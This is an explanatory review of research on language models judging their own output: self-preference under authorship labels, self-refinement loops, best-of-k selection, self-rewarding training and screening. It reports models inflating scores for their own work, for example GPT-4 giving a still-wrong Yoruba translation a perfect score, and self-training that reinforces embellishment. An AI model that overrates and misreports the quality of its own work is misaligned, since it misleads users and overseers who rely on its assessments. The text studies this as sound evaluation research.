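In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges who had chosen the story ingredients, sometimes falsely. For each of the ten judges they assembled 40 pairs, each with one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. The judge had given the two nearly the same score when it didn't know the source. It now scored every selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", three times each. The labels named no model, so a particular model's reputation couldn't affect the result. These are the average scores out of 7:

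| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label added 0.43 points, and the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered its "own" less.

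The label effect also appeared in a follow-up with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Because feasibility fell, the label evidently does more than make a judge lenient. A judge may associate its "own" proposals with ambition, which would make them seem more novel but less practical.

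An earlier test by Panickssery and colleagues had less consistent results. They labelled each summary with the name of the model or other source that supposedly wrote it. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones. On CNN the figures were 0.94 and 0.89, and the labels hardly affected Llama 2's preference on either collection. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) changed the model's supposed identity instead. When told that they were Kingo, a fictional AI model, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted their favourable associations to Kingo. They can't have learned these associations in training, so the assigned identity must have produced the effect.

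A conversation's format can also imply that the model wrote a text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn.

Labels can add a bias, but they can't explain the self-preference found in most experiments, which don't label the texts. In the medical experiment of Ansari and colleagues, the bias was slightly larger without names. Chae and colleagues speculate that recognising a text might affect a judge in the same way as seeing a label. Without labels, they found no self-preference on average, but the judges differed widely, and some may have favoured their own selections while others did the opposite.

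### Judging quality and selecting answers

Guey and Bougault suggest that self-preference depends on the task. In their reading of earlier studies, it is clearest when a model scores or compares the quality of free-form text. It seems weaker when several models discuss a question and select among candidate answers, where the models' tendency to agree with one another may matter more. They didn't test this difference, and the two tasks overlap. Choosing the correct answer to a factual question is also a kind of selection, yet most of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested on such questions kept a significant excess of votes for their own wrong answers.

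Their own experiment tested revision. A model wrote a draft that broke a checkable instruction, such as "no commas", and a program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a model from another family made the same decision in a new one. Models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts, and the models from other families rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7) suggests that, if anything, models were more willing to accept corrections to their own drafts.

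The comparison is rough because it depends on how strict the other model was. Rejection rates ranged from 13.7% to 17.5% across the four author families, but from 8.8% to 43.6% across the models that replaced them. An early pilot with only 11 drafts kept the same judge and changed just the label on the draft. Judges accepted 44.3% of valid edits when the draft was labelled as their own and 43.5% when it was not.

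Shared mistakes would help to explain why the bias is absent here. It is easy to see whether a sentence contains a comma, so a model grading its own text has little opportunity to repeat an error it made when writing, and taste hardly matters. Pombal and colleagues' rubric results are consistent with this. Far more judges clearly favoured themselves on code than on simple instructions like these, although the strongest models were hard to test on the instructions.

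### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about three kinds of text that an experimenter can produce: a paraphrase of the judge's own text, text by a sibling model, and another model's text labelled as the judge's. Researchers have used paraphrases to hide authorship, and Xu and colleagues used them in a test on self-refinement.

Existing results cover part of the table. The medical experiment suggests that sibling models favour each other's answers nearly as much as their own, which fits familiarity and shared mistakes better than self-recognition. Neither familiarity nor shared mistakes would explain why a false label raised scores in the study by Chae and colleagues, so there are probably at least two causes. The predictions below assume that quality stays the same and that the judge sees a label only in the last column.

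| Explanation | The judge's own text, paraphrased | Text by a sibling model | Another model's text, labelled as the judge's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Less favour, if the judge no longer recognises the text | No favour, unless the judge mistakes the text for its own | Favour, if the judge believes the label |
| Familiarity | Less favour, if the new wording is harder for the judge to predict | Favour, to the extent that the judge finds the text predictable | No effect from the label |
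| Shared mistakes | The same favour, if the paraphrase keeps the mistake | Favour where the sibling makes the same mistake | No effect from the label |
| Stated authorship | No favour, with or without the paraphrase | No favour | Favour, whoever wrote the text |

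## Refining the same text again and again

When a judge overlooks its own mistake, the usual result is one wrong grade. In self-refinement, the model's grade also decides what it rewrites and which draft it keeps, so the mistake can affect every later round. Xu and colleagues ran the loop as follows:

1. The model writes a first draft.
2. It lists the errors in the draft, and the experimenters turn the list into a score.
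3. It rewrites the draft to fix the errors it listed.
4. It lists the errors in the rewrite, which gives the rewrite its own score.
5. If the rewrite scores higher than the draft, it replaces the draft. Otherwise the old draft stays.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

In each step the model sees only the latest text and feedback, without the earlier history.

Because of step 5, the model's own score for its text can never fall, whatever happens to the true quality. Here are some invented marks out of ten for model A's summary of the bridge story:

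| Round | A's score for the new text | True score | Does A keep it? | Self-bias of the text A now holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 | 6 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | Yes | +1 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | No | +1 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | Yes | +4 |

A threw away its best summary in round 2 and finished with its worst, while its own score rose by three points. (Some of this can happen without any favour, since keeping the higher of two noisy scores tends to inflate the score.)

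### Gains in one paper, losses in another

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, made the method popular. A model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it up to four times, with all its earlier drafts and criticisms in view. The last version was normally the final output. Across seven tasks, refinement improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, but the tasks differed enormously. These are four of them:

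| Task | Measure | ChatGPT: first → refined | GPT-4: first → refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Share of comparisons won | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Writing a sentence from 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered (%) | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved (%) | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved (%) | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

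The conversation scores add up to 100 because the first and refined replies were compared directly with each other. GPT-4's "gain" of 49 points therefore means that its refined replies won about three in four comparisons. GPT-4 was also the judge, and its preferences on this task had a reported 71% correlation with people's.

In mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to over five points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code. In 61% of them, the feedback suggested an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it put the error in the wrong place. The remaining 6% came from a bad rewrite in response to good feedback.

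A few months later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported that refinement made answers worse. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. They also ran a version in which the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the known correct one. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

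| Model and task | First answer | After two rounds | When correct answers stop the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Some earlier reports of successful self-correction used the version in the last column. Accuracy can't fall in that version, because the model never revises a correct answer. Even random guessing on the second attempt would raise accuracy.

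The same team found a different problem with the concept-sentence task in *Self-Refine*. The original prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use *all* the concepts, and only the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. With a clearer first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, more than the 67.0% it reached after refinement with the original prompt. Refining those better drafts then lowered coverage to 75.1%. So at least part of the original gain came from giving the model an instruction during feedback that the first prompt should have included.

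Some losses were small, though. With one of the feedback prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200.

The two papers may disagree because the benefit of refinement depends on the task. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) notes that the gains in *Self-Refine* were largest on tasks scored by preference and small on reasoning tasks, and attributes the small gains to models' limited ability to find their own errors. Xu and colleagues propose that models overrate their own output and that refinement amplifies this self-bias.

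Self-bias would explain why refinement can fail to help, but not why it can make answers worse. A model that overrates its answer should keep it, as ChatGPT did with its mathematics, but GPT-3.5 abandoned many correct answers to common-sense questions. Jie Huang and colleagues suspect that prompting it to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some, pushed it towards plausible wrong options.

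### Six models and ten rounds

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The main task was translating 100 passages each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. They chose languages with relatively little training data because models already translated languages such as Chinese almost as well as people, which left little to refine. The other two tasks were writing a text from each of 100 sets of about 30 concepts and solving 100 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. All six models did the translations, and the published results on the other two tasks cover GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

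For translations, the model marked each error as minor or major. Each minor error deducted one point and each major error five. Scores ranged from 0 for a perfect translation to a minimum of −25. The model never gave an overall mark, so a translation's score rose only when the model listed fewer or milder errors.

To estimate the true score, the experimenters mostly used BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human-written reference. BLEURT's scores run from roughly 0 to 1, so the experimenters converted them to the human scoring scale using 28,125 earlier translations that had both BLEURT and human scores. A translation at the 30th percentile for BLEURT, for example, got the human score at the 30th percentile.

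The other two tasks had checkable results. A text scored 1 if it contained every concept and 0 otherwise, and a mathematics solution scored 1 if its final answer was correct.

### Measuring lopsided errors

The first statistic is self-bias. Because it is an average, it can hide a pattern. If a model overrates one text by 2 points and underrates two others by 1 point each, its self-bias is zero, even though its errors aren't balanced around zero. The second statistic, *distance skewness*, measures this imbalance. For score errors x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

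distance skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

Both sums run over all ordered pairs, including each error paired with itself. Take the errors {2, 2, −1}, where the model overrated two texts and underrated one:

- **Differences:** A 2 and the −1 differ by 3. There are four such ordered pairs and all the other differences are zero, so the total is 12.
- **Sums:** The four pairs of 2s contribute 4 each, the four mixed pairs 1 each, and the −1 paired with itself 2, so the total is 16 + 4 + 2 = 22.

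The distance skewness here is 1 − 12/22 ≈ 0.45. Distance skewness is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero, as in {2, −2}, and 1 if they are all the same non-zero number, as in {2, 2, 2}. The errors {2, −1, −1} from the example above average zero but have a distance skewness of 0.25.

Distance skewness has no direction, so a model that underrates all its texts can score as high as one that overrates them. Gemini's skewness in Javanese fell at first because Gemini had been underrating its translations, and rose again once it began to overrate them.

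The two statistics also overlap. The errors {−1, 1} have a skewness of 0, but if the model scores each output five points higher, the errors become {4, 6} and the skewness rises to 0.9. When both statistics rise together, as they usually do in this study, the second adds little evidence.

### The Yoruba translations

Self-bias, measured with BLEURT, grew over ten rounds in all four languages. GPT-4 and Gemini had less of it than the other four models, but theirs grew too. The BLEURT scores of their translations hardly improved, while the scores they gave themselves kept rising.

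To check this against human judgement, a graduate student used the same error scale to score 100 Yoruba translations from each of three models, 50 from before refinement and 50 from the tenth round.

| Model | Human score: first → tenth round | Model's own score: first → tenth round | Self-bias: first → tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
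| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

(Gemini's first self-bias should be about 8.4 according to its published scores, so one of the figures is wrong. The bias grew considerably either way.)

GPT-4's translations were no better after ten rounds, but by then it marked hardly any errors in them. GPT-3.5's self-bias increased the least only because it had already given its first drafts an average score of −2.61, which left little room to rise to the maximum of 0.

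In one example, the reference translation describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first draft described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human annotator scored it −11. Two rewrites later, the text read, "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes." The animal, its age and the direction of the change in its health were all still wrong. The human annotator again gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

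A rise like this could be an artefact if the later feedback were garbled and the scoring program found no errors in it. The experimenters checked 1,200 pieces of feedback from the first and fifth rounds. Between 93% and 100% of each model's feedback had the right format, and this share barely changed between rounds.

### Real progress and growing bias

Self-bias can grow even while the text improves. On the concept task, GPT-3.5 included every concept in only about 2% of its first drafts, but in about 20% by the fifth round. Its estimate of its progress rose much faster, so its self-bias grew too. After the fifth round, coverage stopped improving for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4, which started at about 40%, had more self-bias than GPT-3.5 in the early rounds, probably because one or two missing concepts out of 30 are harder to spot than ten.

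Part of this bias may arise because the judge matches words less strictly than the true score, which requires an exact match for every word. One published text by GPT-4 has "removing" and "serving" where the list has "remove" and "serve". A judge could reasonably count both concepts as covered, but in the experiment this would count as self-bias.

Self-bias also grew on the mathematics problems, including in a variant that replaced the model's criticism with a vote. In this variant, the model solved each problem ten more times, and the most common answer replaced its current one if the two differed. An answer that has just won one vote will usually win the next, so it passes whether or not it is correct.

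### Better English, same mistakes

Xu and colleagues found that repeated refinement did make translations from Yoruba by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini more fluent and easier to understand. They measured this with UniEval, a program that rates several qualities of a text separately. The translations didn't become more accurate, so the later drafts expressed the same mistakes in better English. This is a particular risk in translation, because people who need a translation usually can't check it against the original.

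The team then tested whether models prefer text in their own style. Madlad400-10b, a separate translation system, translated 100 Yoruba passages, and each of the three models paraphrased the results in its own style, without being asked to improve the translations. Before paraphrasing, GPT-4 and Gemini scored Madlad's translations lower than BLEURT did. After paraphrasing, all three models' scores rose relative to BLEURT's, mainly because the paraphrases were worse translations but the models rated them as better.

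This fits the familiarity explanation, since a model's paraphrase is likely to be more predictable to it than the original wording. But a paraphrase may also remove clumsy English, which a model can easily detect, while leaving or adding mistranslations that are harder for it to detect. In that case, the model would score another model's paraphrases as highly as its own. Having GPT-4 and Gemini score each other's paraphrases would separate the two explanations.

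### Outside feedback and larger models

The experimenters next replaced the model's own criticism with feedback from InstructScore, a model trained to find translation errors. Its feedback identified each error's location, type and severity, but not how to correct it. Over five rounds, the translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved steadily according to BLEURT, and the gap between the feedback score and the BLEURT score was much smaller than with self-feedback.

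In the example about the mice, GPT-4 corrected its translation of the animals and the direction of their recovery in one round, and of their age in the next. The human score went from −11 to −2 and then to −1. So GPT-4 could already translate the passage much better, and only needed a reliable account of its errors.

However, InstructScore had seen the reference translation, much as one version of Jie Huang and colleagues' loop used the correct answers. The test shows that models can use accurate feedback, but a user who already had a good translation wouldn't need the loop. An outside judge without the reference might miss the same errors as GPT-4. InstructScore also produced the scores in this test, so the remaining gap measures InstructScore's error, not how GPT-4 rates its own translations.

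Xu and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama 2 on Yoruba. Self-bias kept growing in the 7B and 13B models but levelled off in the 70B model after the fifth round. They conclude that larger models are more resistant to self-bias and may be better at correcting themselves.

The scoring scale makes this conclusion less secure. No score can exceed 0, so a translation with a true score of −22 can be overrated by up to 22 points, but one with a true score of −10 by at most 10. A better translator may therefore show less self-bias even if it is no better at detecting its own errors. The comparison also covers only one model family and one language.

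### How much of this is self-preference?

The human check is small, but chance probably doesn't explain the main result. If score errors typically vary by about 8 points between translations, the change between two sets of 50 has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The increases for GPT-4 (6.5 points) and Gemini (about 8 or 9) are well above that, but GPT-3.5's increase of 2.3 points is not.

Relying on one annotator is a bigger problem for measuring the level of bias than its growth. Without a second annotator for comparison, there is no way to tell how strict this one was. A strict annotator makes every model look too generous to itself, but this happens in both rounds, so the effect cancels out when one round is subtracted from the other.

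The evidence for Javanese, Armenian and Igbo depends on BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a single reference. It can miss an improvement if the better wording moves away from that reference. Human scores for Yoruba showed no improvement either, which makes it less likely that BLEURT missed a large one, but it could still have done so in the other three languages.

The most serious gap is the lack of a general control for leniency. By the tenth round GPT-3.5 listed practically no errors in its own translations, but it might have listed practically none in any translation. The scores for Madlad's translations are a partial control, and they suggest that GPT-4 and Gemini aren't lenient towards all translations. But Madlad is a different kind of system, its translations were unrefined, and the reference was BLEURT rather than a person, so the results can't simply be subtracted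 from the human-rated figures.

Favouritism isn't the only plausible explanation for the growth. Each round removes errors that the model can detect, so after ten rounds most of the remaining errors are ones it can't, and it gives the text a high score. Another model that misses the same errors would also score the text highly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model's scores for its own text become less reliable the longer it refines the text, but it doesn't show that the model increasingly prefers the text because it is its own.

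### Self-correction in newer models

Recent results are more encouraging on some tests, especially hard ones. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared eleven correction methods on seven datasets covering common sense, mathematics and code, with about 100 items from each. Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It added only about one percentage point on an easier common-sense test.

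There is a simple reason to expect larger gains on harder tests. Let a be the share of questions a model first answers correctly, m the share of those correct answers that it then spoils, and c the share of its wrong answers that it repairs. Then

accuracy after correction = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c

A model that starts at 95.5%, as GPT-4 did in school mathematics, has to repair wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils correct ones just to break even. Tie and colleagues measured both rates for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a method called Chain-of-Verification. The last column below applies the formula to Claude's published accuracy without correction. All figures are percentages:

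| Test | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Calculated accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3 | 31.6 | 8.1 | 51.1 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 81.5 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3 | 52.1 | 6.7 | 88.5 |

These rates imply almost no gain on two of the three tests, although the experimenters present them as good news. This calculation is rough, because the initial answers seem to have come from several models, not just Claude.

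The large gain on GPQA also needs some caution. The questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the average first score was 18.6%, and three models scored below 10%. Unless the experimenters withheld the options, something probably went wrong with many first answers, such as their format, and a second attempt may have fixed it. This would be the same problem as the weak first prompt in *Self-Refine*.

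Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and are supposed to check their work along the way. Tie and colleagues conclude that extra correction brings them only marginal gains and takes a lot of time. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which they classify as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1. But another of their reasoning models, QwQ-32B, improved considerably on most tests. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the more pessimistic claim that self-refinement in reasoning models fails without feedback based on the right answer.

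*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test. It covered 34 models and 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and let the models revise their answers over five turns. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a hidden checklist of about ten items. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and gained only 1.8 points across the turns, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.8 points, but it improved noticeably on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

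When the models were told which checklist items they had missed, most of the large ones scored above 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of 79.7 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is identifying what needs fixing, which agrees with both *Self-Refine* and the translation experiment. But the checklist also contains the grader's requirements, and a model may fail to guess these even if it doesn't overrate its own work. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

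Some researchers now train models specifically for revision. *ThinkTwice* (2026) trains a model first to solve a batch of problems, then to improve one of its own solutions to each. Such training might teach a model to find its errors, or only to rewrite more skilfully. To find out which, researchers would need to check the model's judgments of its solutions as well as its final answers.

The closest test of whether refinement makes a newer model overconfident is by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy* (a different Huang, Liangjie). They repeatedly asked two small models to review and revise their answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One was Llama 2 7B, and the other was an 8B Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The measure was *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence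 and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

A model that is 90% confident in every answer but gets 60% right has a calibration error of 0.3. Liangjie Huang and colleagues report that overconfidence grew as the models kept revising. The reasoning model started with a much larger calibration error than Llama 2, and it stayed high. Yet when the reasoning model reasoned at length, its accuracy improved over the rounds, so a model can get better at a task while its confidence remains poorly matched to its accuracy.

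The study measured confidence in multiple-choice answers, which differs from scoring a piece of writing, and neither model rated the other's answers. Tie and Lee's benchmarks also don't compare a model's score for its own draft with the draft's true quality in each round. There seems to be no direct repeat of the 2024 experiment on current reasoning models, so it isn't known whether their self-bias grows in the same way. A repeat could also have each model score the other models' drafts from every round, which the original didn't do. If GPT-4's successors came to overrate another model's tenth draft as much as their own, the growing bias would come from how refinement changes a text rather than from who wrote it.

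## Choosing among candidates and screening in rounds

In best-of-k selection, the model doesn't rewrite anything, but it still uses its own scores to choose which text to keep. Xu and colleagues tested this with three of their six models on translations from Yoruba, using the same error scale as before, from 0 (perfect) down to −25. For each passage, the model wrote between 1 and 32 translations and scored them itself. The table shows the self-bias of the chosen translations. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical judge that makes random errors but has no bias.

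| Translations to choose from (k) | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeekMoE 16B | Unbiased, noisy judge (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 2.07 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that selection amplifies self-bias. They also conclude that training a model on its own winning outputs could increase the bias further, but they didn't train a model to test this.

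### Why winners get inflated scores

The last column shows that self-bias would rise with k even if the judge were unbiased. Suppose model A writes several summaries of the bridge story that are all equally good. Its score for each is the true quality plus a random error that averages zero. If A keeps the highest-scoring summary, it will tend to keep one that it overrated. With normally distributed errors, it overrates the winner of 4 by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the winner of 32 by 2.07.

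Random scoring errors of a plausible size would produce much of the pattern in the table. Llama 2's self-bias rose by about 12 points between k = 1 and k = 32. Errors with a standard deviation of 5.9 points would cause the same rise, and that size is plausible because a single major translation error lowers a score by 5 points. They would put self-bias at about 14.8 for k = 4 and 17.1 for k = 8, compared with the measured 14.1 and 19.8. They wouldn't explain the 8.75 points at k = 1, where there is only one candidate.

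Llama 2's figures probably level off because no score can exceed 0. Once the model has given a translation a 0, meaning no errors, further samples can't raise the winning score.

Mixtral's dip in self-bias at k = 4 is harder to interpret. Picking the highest of four scores can't lower the average score Mixtral gives the winners, so if its self-bias really fell, their true quality must have risen by more than that score did, which would mean selection was working well. The dip could also be chance, since the paper's other experiments used only about 100 passages per language.

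In practice, some candidates are better than others, and selection then has two effects. Let σₜ be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, σₑ the standard deviation of the judge's errors, and m the number in the last column of the table. If the errors are unrelated to quality, then on average

true gain from selection = m × σₜ² / √(σₜ² + σₑ²)

overrating of the winner = m × σₑ² / √(σₜ² + σₑ²)

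With σₜ = σₑ = 1 and k = 32, the winner is 1.46 points better than an average candidate, and the judge overrates it by another 1.46 points. Self-bias can therefore grow while quality improves. The published table gives only the bias and its skewness, so it doesn't show whether selection made the translations better or worse.

Selection is harmful when the judge mistakenly rewards a trait that lowers quality. If a judge rewards fluent English and overlooks mistranslations, a larger pool of candidates gives it more chances to pick a fluent but wrong translation.

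Two controls would help separate these possibilities. First, the model could score each winner again in a new conversation. The random error that helped a translation win wouldn't repeat, so any remaining overrating would be systematic. Second, the same model could choose among k translations by another model, with similar quality and spread. If it overrated those winners just as much, the cause would be general leniency or blind spots. Only extra overrating of its own winners would count as self-preference.

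The self-refinement rule of keeping a new draft only if it scores higher has the same effect. After ten rounds, the surviving draft has the highest of eleven scores. If the quality never changed and the errors were independent, the model would overrate that draft by 1.59 standard deviations. Random errors of about 4 points would then be enough to produce GPT-4's entire increase in self-bias on the Yoruba translations. Chance probably contributes less than this, because a rewrite shares much of its wording with the previous draft, so the judge probably makes many of the same errors on both.

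### Training on the winners

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, turned this kind of selection into a training method. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers, plus 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The resulting model then produced its own training data:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
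3. It scores every answer out of 5, three times, and the experimenters take the average.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a training pair. If the scores are equal, the experimenters discard the pair.
5. Training on these pairs makes the winning answers more probable relative to the losing ones. The method is called *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO.
6. The new model repeats the process, now with itself as the judge.

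Step 5 trains the model on the choices made in step 4, including the wrong ones. Suppose model A gives its highest score to "In a landmark vote, the council approved £2 million to transform the town's bridge", and its lowest to "Council votes 7–4 to shut bridge for six months. Cost: £2 million." The first summary adds a claim that isn't in the story and leaves out the closure. Training on this pair makes A more likely to embellish and less likely to report the facts plainly. The trained model also grades the next batch, and may favour embellishment more strongly than before.

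The method reduces random mistakes by comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers and by averaging three scores. If quality and scoring errors vary by the same amount, a judge will put a random pair of answers in the wrong order 25% of the time, but the highest- and lowest-scoring of four only about 11% of the time. Averaging lowers the error rate further. Neither step helps with a mistake that the model makes every time it reads the text.

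The scoring instructions could also favour the model's own style. An answer earns the fourth of the five points if it "is clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective" and is helpful and well organised. A plain, human-sounding answer could lose that point even if its content were just as good.

Even so, the model's win rate rose on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. The first model won 9.9% of comparisons, which increased to 15.4% after one round of training on its own choices and 20.4% after two. Since GPT-4 was the judge, the increase can't be due only to the model rating its own answers more highly, although GPT-4 may share some of its preferences. The training didn't improve mathematics or logical reasoning, possibly because the model often can't identify which of its own solutions is right.

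### Does the error grow?

Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became a better judge as training went on. They measured this by comparing its rankings with human rankings of answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Because people wrote those answers, the test doesn't show whether the model got better at grading its own. A model could learn to rank human answers well and still miss its own mistakes as often as before, or more often.

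Smaller models seem to benefit less. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) report in *CREAM* that the gains may fade after several rounds in models with about 7 billion parameters. They suspect this happens because errors in the scores accumulate. In their account, the errors begin when two answers are about equally good and the method still makes the model pick a winner. Training then treats a mostly random label as certain.

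Their remedy is to have the previous version of the model rank the same answers. If the two rankings differ, training gives the preference less weight. This could remove labels that change from one version to the next, but not mistakes that both versions make, and they are likely to share many because one was trained from the other.

The small models in this method also judge differently from Yuan's. An answer's score is based on how much more probable the answer is under the current model than under a reference version, because Wang and colleagues consider models of this size too weak to read an answer and state a mark. Fading gains here are therefore only indirect evidence about judges that give written verdicts.

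*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an even simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability the model gives its own answer. With this reward, familiar text scores high by definition. As a simplified example of repeated training, suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1.

| Answer | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
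|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This procedure helps or harms depending on whether the model was mostly right to begin with. Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% without outside help if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is correct. In the latter case, the model's confidence in its wrong answer also increases.

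Another approach is to train the judge as well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model writes answers, grades them, and then grades its own grading. Its developers argue that if the judge doesn't improve, its feedback stops being useful and the model learns to exploit the judge's flaws. But because the same model does the grading and checks it, it may approve its own mistakes.

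Together, these studies show that a model can learn something useful from its own choices, at least for a few rounds. They also give a plausible reason for errors to build up, but fading gains don't establish that self-bias is growing, because gains can also fade when a model has little left to learn from the data. A direct test would compare the model's scores for its own answers with outside scores after every round, and make the same comparison for answers from a model that wasn't being trained.

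### Screening a mixed pool

In screening, the judge's own texts may compete with texts by others. Suppose a pool has 50 texts by the judge and 50 by other authors, all of equal quality. In each round the judge keeps half of the pool, and its own texts are 1.5 times as likely to pass. In the first round, 30 of its own texts survive and 20 of the others. After n rounds, the ratio of its own texts to the others is 1.5ⁿ, so

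own share = 1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ)

A modest advantage in each round compounds, giving 60% after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three.

The calculation assumes that the judge forms a fresh opinion in every round. Suppose instead that it scores every text once, adds about half a standard deviation to the scores of its own texts, and uses the same scores for every cut. Its share then grows more slowly:

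| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts left | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12 or 13 |
| Own share, with new verdicts in each round | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| Own share, with one fixed set of scores | 50% | 60% | 66% | 70% |

If each text keeps the same score throughout, three rounds of halving give the same result as one cut to the top eighth. A stricter cut still increases the share of surviving texts that the judge wrote, because a small bonus for its own texts matters more when only the highest scores survive. Rescoring the texts each round increases that share further, because the judge applies the bonus again to texts that have already benefited from it.

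A fair judge in the final can't undo this. If it picks the winner from the last 12 or 13 texts without favouring any author, it will still choose one of the first judge's texts 77% of the time. Suppose the best text in the pool came from another author, and the first judge didn't detect that it was better. Its chance of surviving all three rounds would be about 6%, compared with 19% for one of the judge's own texts. A real judge would probably detect some of the difference in quality, which would improve those odds, but later judges can't recover a text that it drops in the first round.

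### A second check by the same model

Checking the survivors again helps only to the extent that the second check makes different errors from the first. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own bad texts. If the second check's errors are independent of the first's, a bad text has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of passing both. If both checks make the same errors, the figure stays at 30%.

Most cases lie in between. If p is the false-pass rate and ρ is the correlation between the errors of the two checks, then

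chance of passing both = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

| Correlation between the errors | Bad texts that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 1 | 30% |

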